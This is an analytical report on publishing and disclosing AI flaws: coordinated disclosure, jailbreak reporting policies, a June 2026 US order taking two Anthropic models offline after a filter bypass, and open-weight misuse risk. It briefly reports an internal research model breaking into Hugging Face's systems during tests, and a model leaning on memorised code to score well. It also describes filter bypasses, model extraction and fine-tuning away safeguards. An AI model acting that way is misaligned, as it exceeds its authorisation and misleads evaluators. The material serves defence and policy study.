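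Defenders need a fix to exist and to be practical to deploy widely. Software does well on both counts because patches are quick to write and install. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Nuclear technology is even harder to defend against, since a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves from a nuclear weapon.

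Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to decide. By that standard Joliot's group was wrong, because its fear of being beaten to publication helped defeat a plan that most other laboratories had accepted. But the standard is demanding in a field with no such plan, because researchers who withhold a finding may lose credit and funding while it comes out anyway.

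Shevlane and Dafoe applied their framework to AI and tentatively concluded that publication would help misuse more than prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Nobody can patch the social habits that AI imitations exploit, as the EFF had argued about fake text. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice, and software to detect fakes might have to monitor private calls. Attackers can also train their systems to avoid detection. Large technology companies often have to provide the defences, but they employ many AI researchers and may not need the published paper.

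That analysis predates AI models that are good at finding software vulnerabilities. The same framework supports publishing findings about software vulnerabilities, at least in software that updates easily, more than findings that could help someone make a biological virus. This favours separate rules for different AI capabilities over a single rule for all AI research.

### How far the precedents fit AI

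AI developers resemble the physicists of 1939 more than those of 1940. They compete with each other, some are in rival countries, and they have no common enemy. They don't need a journal editor's permission to publish. An agreement among American companies alone could fail if a foreign developer published the same work, as French physicists did in 1939.

The graphite story is a better analogy for publishing research ideas than for publishing model weights. A developer without enough advanced chips can't make full use of a new training method, just as Germany couldn't have made full use of Fermi's measurement without purer carbon. But with published weights, someone has already done the expensive training, so downloading them is like getting the purified graphite along with the measurement.

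Cryptography is a closer match in other ways, since companies want to use the technology and many of the researchers work outside government. A review scheme like the NSA's would be much harder to run for AI, where researchers publish many thousands of papers a year on a wide range of subjects. However, the mild consequences of publishing cryptography are weak evidence that AI research is safe to publish. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while AI can also help them attack others. Inman also attributed the limited harm to a lack of demand, but demand for AI is high.

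The funding controls in biology would have little effect on leading AI companies, which pay for their own research. Tiered access is easier to copy. A company could publish the general results of a safety test and leave the most dangerous details with an independent organisation that vets applicants. To avoid the H5N1 board's mistake, the company would have to choose that organisation and agree the rules before it had anything urgent to share.

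It should also decide how long the restrictions will last. Wasil and colleagues point out that withholding, unlike publishing, is reversible. But in practice a secret can outlast any reason for keeping it, as GCHQ's did.

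## How flaws in AI systems are reported, and what carries over from software security

Under coordinated disclosure, the standard practice in software security, the person who finds a flaw sets a publication date at the start so that the flaw doesn't stay secret longer than necessary. This works well for ordinary bugs and has worked for some flaws in AI models, but many other AI flaws have no complete fix, affect several companies at once, or involve behaviour that companies don't treat as a flaw.

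### From secrecy to deadlines

Security researchers and software companies reached this compromise after a long dispute. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2005) described arguments for full and instant disclosure and for limited disclosure or none. Those who favoured secrecy thought that publishing a flaw before a patch existed mostly helped attackers. Their opponents replied that attackers might already know about the flaw, that customers couldn't protect themselves if they hadn't been told about it, and that companies had little reason to pay for a fix unless they feared publicity.

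Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether vendors release patches sooner when flaws are made public. They used records from the security site SecurityFocus and from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors. They found that, at any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public.

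A 2006 version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, put the increase at 137% and estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. If a vendor had a 10% chance of patching a secret flaw in any week, the chance that a patch had appeared would pass 50% in the seventh week. Making the flaw public would raise the weekly chance by 137%, to about 24%, and the chance that a patch had appeared would pass 50% in the third week.

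Those figures measure how fast vendors produced patches, not how many customers attackers harmed in the meantime. Publishing early could speed up both the patch and the attacks. Coordinated disclosure is meant to get most of the speed with less risk to customers, because the finder threatens to publish but usually doesn't have to before customers have a fix.

The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for unknown flaws in popular software since 2014. Under the policy explained by Google Project Zero (2019), a vendor gets 90 days to release a fix. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. If it doesn't, the team publishes at the deadline.

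Some fixes took more than six months around 2014, according to Willis (2020), but by 2019 vendors were fixing 97.7% of the team's findings on time. Schoen (2022) counted 376 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021. Vendors fixed 351, declined to fix 14 and had left 11 open, three of them still within the deadline. These figures have no comparison group, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons too, but the figures are consistent with what Arora and colleagues found.

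Project Zero has since begun publishing some information even earlier, in a trial announced by Willis (2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor and product and gives the deadline, but does not describe the flaw.

The United States requires its civilian agencies to have a disclosure policy, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt a coordinated disclosure process, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

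### Why a model is harder to patch than a program

A programmer with a good bug report can usually find the faulty lines, change them and check that the attack no longer works. A flaw in a model can't be traced to specific lines of code in this way. The model may give a dangerous answer on one attempt and refuse on the next, and Longpre and colleagues point out that there is no clear boundary between exploited and unexploited models. The developer can train the model further or add a filter, but either may only make an attack harder, not impossible, and may also make the model refuse more harmless requests. A 90-day deadline can therefore pass without a real fix.

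Disclosure also depends on who has the weights. The developer of a closed model can change it overnight, which makes repairs easier, but users often can't see which version they are using. Someone who reports a flaw may then be unable to reproduce it and prove the report was right. Open-weight models don't have this problem, but their developers can't update copies already in use, so delaying publication of a flaw mainly gives people time to build protections around those copies.

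Researchers may also not know whom to tell, since one attack may work on several companies' models, as those of Zou and colleagues did. Software has shared flaws too, and centres like CERT exist partly to coordinate the response. But with AI, nobody may know which models share a weakness until someone tests each one. Many products also run on another company's model, so the maker of an app may receive a report about a model it can't alter.

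### Which flaws companies want to hear about

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied what AI companies invite outsiders to report. They searched bug bounty platforms, search engines and company websites for the reporting policies of 264 vendors taken from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner. The vendors ranged from developers of large models to makers of data-science software. The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% paid rewards for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than a contact address.

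Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them first sorted the same 100 passages separately and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw. The selection below includes prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document make a model act against its user's wishes.

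| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Extracting a model's weights or design | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Companies almost always accept a report when the result would be a security breach in any other product. They are much less willing to accept one when the problem is the content of the model's answers. Eight companies excluded flaws without a demonstrable security impact, seven described the behaviour as expected of such a model, and five objected that the results were hard to reproduce. OpenAI's policy excluded some problems because nobody could fix them directly. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session.

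Google's reason makes sense for a programme meant to protect customers from attackers, but less so when the customer is attacking someone else, for example by using a jailbroken model to write scam emails.

An excluded flaw may still reach someone who can deal with it. Google has a separate channel for abuse risks, and OpenAI accepts reports through another route that pays no reward. Cursor's developer fixed a prompt injection flaw in the coding tool even though its policy didn't mention AI. Still, Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents involving vendors in their sample, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of problems that make good stories. The researchers asked vendors to track these problems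 and let outsiders study the data, without asking them to pay for all such reports.

### Recovering hidden details of commercial models

Companies have a reason to accept reports about model extraction, since the flaw threatens their own property. A 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, is a good example of coordinated disclosure working in AI. The team recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, by sending queries through a public programming interface, for less than $20. They also learned each model's width, which is how many numbers it uses internally to represent a piece of text (1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage).

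They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, and estimated that recovering its entire final layer would cost under $2,000. Competitors can roughly estimate a model's size from its width, and OpenAI had kept that size secret.

The team got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. It told every service it knew to be vulnerable, and some others in case a variant of the attack worked on them. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The paper explains the method and gives the widths of the two older models, but leaves out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request.

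Coordinated disclosure suited this flaw because researchers had only a few companies to tell, and those companies could defend themselves by changing an interface without retraining a model. Leaving out the number did little harm to other researchers, who still had the method and two confirmed results. The omission protected OpenAI's trade secret more than it protected the public. That seems a reasonable concession in return for the company's cooperation, but it would be less reasonable if a company asked researchers to leave out something its customers needed to know.

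### Safe harbours for researchers

Carlini's team had permission for the riskiest part of its work. Many independent researchers have no such permission, and they may break a company's terms of service just by testing its model. For example, a researcher has to ask a model for help with a crime to find out whether it will help. The company could then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

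A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. In the United States, exemptions from copyright law also allow some security research on protected systems. The OECD and the European Union have promoted immunity for researchers who stay within authorised programmes.

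A company can only make this promise about its own systems. Someone who wants to try one attack on five companies' models needs five safe harbours, possibly with five sets of rules, and some programmes admit only invited researchers. A company could also make the protection conditional on its approval of anything the researcher publishes, which would give it a veto over bad news. (Outsiders whom a company hires to test its models work under contracts, which can restrict them in other ways.)

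A company also cannot authorise everything a researcher might do. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves one as evidence may be committing a crime, whatever the developer has promised. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only one gave guidance about this.

### A shared form for reporting AI flaws

A researcher with legal protection still has to work out where to send the report. Longpre and others complained in 2025 that reporting an AI flaw was needlessly difficult and that the various reporting systems didn't work together. They defined a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. Under that definition, biased answers can be reported as flaws, as can data leaks.

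For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Two asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who receive reports said they needed this to decide what to handle first. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

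Their answer, presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in 2026, is an open-source form that begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

A "yes" to the last question ends the normal process and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The first two answers determine which questions come next. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, so a finder can file a short report or a thorough one.

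Suppose a researcher discovers that assistants from three companies can all be made to leak private data. The researcher names the three models in the FLARE-AI form, which suggests whom to tell. The form then produces one machine-readable report, which the researcher can send to all three companies and CERT at once. Researchers who prefer to contact the recipients themselves can download the report, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

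The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025, and had security researchers use early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found. After these sessions, the team clarified ambiguous terms and added an "unknown" option to questions that needed one. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

FLARE-AI should at least save finders from entering the same details repeatedly. But a company can still ignore a well-written report. Arora and colleagues found that publicity made vendors act faster, and FLARE-AI lets the finder decide whether and when to publish. Sending a report to more people also means that more people could leak the flaw before it is fixed.

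### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government received a report of a flaw in a safeguard within days of a model's release, and issued an order that took two models offline. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Like the 5.2 versions that followed in November, they shared one underlying model that was exceptionally good at hacking. Fable was public and had strong cybersecurity filters, while Mythos went only to a small group of trusted partners.

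Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable's filters. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). So far this was ordinary coordinated disclosure, though Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

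On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that other companies' models were a concern too. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

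Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given it only verbal evidence. But the company had also reviewed a report it believed was behind the order.

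The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Herrera and Nolan described this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. A legal researcher told them the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

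Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a vulnerability.

The company had an interest in that result, but security experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, led an open letter arguing that the order took the best tools away from defenders. More than 100 people had signed the letter by the time SC Media covered it.

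A government official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a national security threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On that view, the particular vulnerabilities mattered less than what else the bypassed filter might have been blocking. Fortune also cited a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China of having used the bypass. That would explain the government's hurry, although if Anthropic's tests were right, the group could have got the same results from other models.

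Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA found the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more, an official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless coding requests. This repair was possible within weeks, but it did not remove the broader weakness. Anthropic still thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

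The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). By then, OpenAI was limiting its own new model to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

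### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

The trouble in June arose partly because the two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its four criteria are how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it.

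The first criterion is marginal risk, applied to a flaw instead of a whole model. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score low on it. The last criterion gives finders a reason to report privately, because publishing a technique makes it easier to obtain, which raises its severity. However, the draft as Anthropic described it doesn't specify who decides the score when a developer and a government disagree, as they did on 12 June.

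Anthropic also opened a programme for outsiders to report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable, and promised to notify the government of significant ones. A report to the company may therefore reach the government as well. Some researchers might welcome that, because it pressures a developer that would otherwise be slow to act. Others might keep quiet if they think millions of people could lose access to a tool over a minor finding. A competitor might see an advantage in going straight to officials.

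Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, whereas Project Zero would have given it 90 days. A short deadline is less unreasonable for a hosted model than for software on customers' machines, because the developer can switch the model off while fixing it. The order could take effect in an evening only because Anthropic held the weights. A similar order could not have taken effect that way for Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the results in Amazon's report.

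## Whether releasing model weights adds to the risk of misuse

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a developer has to estimate beforehand how much they would help someone do harm. OpenAI made a detailed estimate for its gpt-oss models in 2025 and found little added risk. Open models have become much better at hacking since then, and they usually match the best public closed models from two to eight months earlier. Whether withholding a model for that long is worthwhile depends on who can get something similar in the meantime.

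### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst that attackers could do with it. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, but OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that this tests only the released version, which attackers can alter.

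The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They played the attacker, using OpenAI's training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

They compared these with three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

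The biology version could browse the web, and its training data included laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. OpenAI gave it four tests. One consisted of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and another covered practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. In the other two, the model had to find errors in laboratory work. For one of these, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had used and that nobody could find online.

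The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them. The altered version beat the experts' score of roughly 20%, but it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures. It beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and scored lower on the other three tests. On four further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1.

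The altered gpt-oss was generally the best open model at biology, though often by a small margin. The researchers hadn't given the other open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead. When gpt-oss had neither that training nor a web browser, at least one other open model performed at or near its level on most of the tests.

The hacking version of gpt-oss was trained on 264 puzzles from security competitions. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and remained below o3's. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from poor general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That might be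 practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then published the weights.

The researchers acknowledged that a real attacker might do better with more training data or more elaborate tools. The finding also depends on when the test was done. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High for biology. If open models follow closed ones by a matter of months, a reassuring result from a test like this applies only to a particular model at a particular time.

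### How far open models trail closed ones

To express the difference in months, a tester finds the first public closed model that scored at least as high as an open model and counts the time between their releases. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The gap grows by a day each day until an open model beats Kimi's score. None had by 3 December, when the gap was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

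Others have used the same approach with different tests. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of that index to measure hacking ability. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in 2026.

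| Estimate | Abilities tested | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | Average of the leading open models | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
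| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the gap vary with both the models and the tests. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older on short hacking tasks but did worse than one seven months older on a long simulated attack. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests, whose questions developers could have seen, and 8 to 10 months on private ones. All these figures leave out closed models that companies use internally before release, so the most advanced laboratories are further ahead than the table suggests.

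AISI's comparison is useful because it measures a dangerous ability directly. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems a data analyst could solve to ones that require more than ten years' experience in computer security. GLM-5.2, released by Z.AI in June, did about as well as closed models from February at every level of difficulty.

AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025. In similar tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models. The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one attempt at the network cost about $85 with the closed models,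 $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. On average it reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. But the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

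The same assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, including credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

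Closed models made a large jump in April with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its July comparison couldn't show whether open models would repeat it. On one test, ExploitBench, an open model came close within about four months. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in August, the model built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic benefits from this result because it competes with Z.AI and has campaigned for testing rules.

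The security company Irregular also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a different test, the model had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, it had drawn on its memory of the original code. It might do worse on private code it had never seen. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memory in this way, so it is unclear whether memory makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

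### Whom withholding delays

A gap of several months measures how long a closed developer can keep an ability away from people who rely on free weights, not whether those people are mostly attackers or defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) addresses this problem with a mathematical model that compares sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, with the many companies and volunteers who protect software. If a laboratory withholds its model, both groups look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's outputs, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release.

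The basic version has five variables:

- λ_S is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute, and λ_D is the same rate for defenders. The average wait in years is 1/λ, so a rate of 2 means six months.
- q_S and q_D measure how useful the model is to adversaries and to defenders.
- t is the number of years after the decision at which the two groups are compared.

Commey assumes that groups without a substitute find one at a constant rate λ, so the chance that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights helps only groups that would otherwise still have no substitute, so it adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability.

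It follows that withholding gives adversaries more use of the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D).

Suppose the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1) and their capabilities are compared after one year. In one of Commey's examples, if the weights are withheld, adversaries wait five years on average for the capability (λ_S = 0.2) and defenders wait eight months (λ_D = 1.5). Publishing adds e^(−0.2), or 0.82, to the adversaries' capability and e^(−1.5), or 0.22, to the defenders'. Adversaries gain 3.7 times as much, so withholding the weights helps.

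If adversaries wait six months (λ_S = 2) and defenders two years (λ_D = 0.5), publishing adds 0.14 to the adversaries' capability and 0.61 to the defenders'. In this case, withholding the model does little to hinder adversaries and mostly keeps it from people who would use it for protection.

Meeting the condition isn't enough to justify publishing, however. If the model were five times as useful to adversaries, they would gain 0.68 in the second example, more than the defenders do. Publishing also helps opportunists, who would misuse a free model but wouldn't go to much trouble to get one. Because they have almost no chance of finding a substitute, they gain nearly the full benefit of 1. In the second example, defenders gain 0.47 more than sophisticated adversaries. If opportunists do even half as much harm with the model as defenders do good with it, that harm outweighs the defenders' advantage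 and withholding is better.

A laboratory can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This only helps if the defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. Commey gives the probability as

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish and τ is the length of the head start in years. Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). With Commey's illustrative values (μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 0.95), two weeks would give a defender about a 9% chance of finishing in time. Six months would give about 60%.

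Defenders vary a lot in practice. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, pointed out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on which assumptions Commey included, so they aren't probabilities. Keeping the model closed was best in 32.3% of cases with a wider range of assumptions and in 7.7% with a narrower range.

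The evidence doesn't yet provide values for λ_S and λ_D. The gap between open and closed models is a poor substitute for them, since a group may be unable to run a model it can download. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A state agency could obtain and operate that hardware much more easily than a small hospital could, so releasing a very large model may help sophisticated adversaries sooner than it helps most defenders.

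### Safeguards that might survive release

People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The safeguards may still deter casual users, which is why publishing with safeguards usually does better in Commey's comparison than publishing without them. Stopping a determined attacker would take a more durable defence, and the most promising candidate so far is filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

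In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data makes it harder to add dangerous knowledge to a model later. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing material relevant to biological threats from the training text for some of them. These filtered models did much worse than the others on tests of that subject and equally well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods that developers apply after the initial training.

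Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes, but it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI tried a milder version with gpt-oss, roughly halving several biology-related datasets. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full data. Half of a large collection may still be enough for a model to learn from, which could explain why the stricter filtering by O'Brien and colleagues was more successful.

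A model trained on filtered data can still use a search engine to look up much of what it never learned. Web browsing was one of the main reasons OpenAI's altered model got better at biology. Filtering is also untested on models close to the size of today's largest open ones. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and researchers don't know whether larger models need more thorough filtering.

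*Open Technical Problems* lists 16 unsolved problems, including how to filter training data in many languages and whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. It may not suit hacking at all, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering would then be most useful in biology, where defence is slow, and least useful in hacking, where open models have recently improved fastest.

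Other problems on the list concern training methods that would make safeguards harder to undo. The rest concern how to test models that people have tampered with, how to release models in stages, and how to trace the spread and use of copies.

### Recorded misuse of open and closed models

The clearest evidence of harm from open weights involves images. According to *Open Technical Problems*, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Researchers have also found open-weight language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

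People have also misused closed models. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of an espionage campaign, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the company revealed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards.

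A closed model also carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, though no criminal was using it. OpenAI's investigation found that an internal research model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during security tests run with reduced safeguards.

Counting such cases can't show whether open or closed models are more dangerous, because misuse of open models is harder to detect. Anthropic found the biological misuse partly because it runs Claude on its own systems and can see how people use it. When someone runs an open model on a private computer, nobody else can see how they use it. Investigators would have to work backwards from the damage, and they may not be able to tell which model wrote a piece of malicious code. A longer list of incidents involving closed models may therefore mean that their developers are better at noticing misuse.

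The availability of a model also doesn't show how much harm it causes. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face labeled as no longer refusing requests, but people download these for many reasons, including research and impatience with refusals. The security company Mindgard got one of Moonshot AI's earlier models to produce instructions for weapons. This showed that the model's safeguards were weak, but not how much marginal risk the model added.

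The absence of attacks is also weak evidence when attacks are rare. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against spending political effort on a ban before the first serious harm. It predicts that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come first and prompt governments to act. Most bioterrorists have also been incompetent, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero.

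The essay admits that AI might improve so fast that nobody attempts an attack while models are between those two levels. Suppose someone attempts one every two years on average, and models take a year to go from the lower level to the higher. The chance of no attempt in that year is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, so there would probably be no warning. The author thinks AI would make attacks more frequent, and that hacking alone would alarm governments enough to act. But by then people would already have copies of the weights, and a ban could only stop later releases.

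### Which arguments the numbers support

Supporters of publishing by default say that secrecy gains little time, and the measured gaps of a few months mostly support this claim. But a delay of a few months helps more in computer security, where defenders can update software quickly, than in biology.

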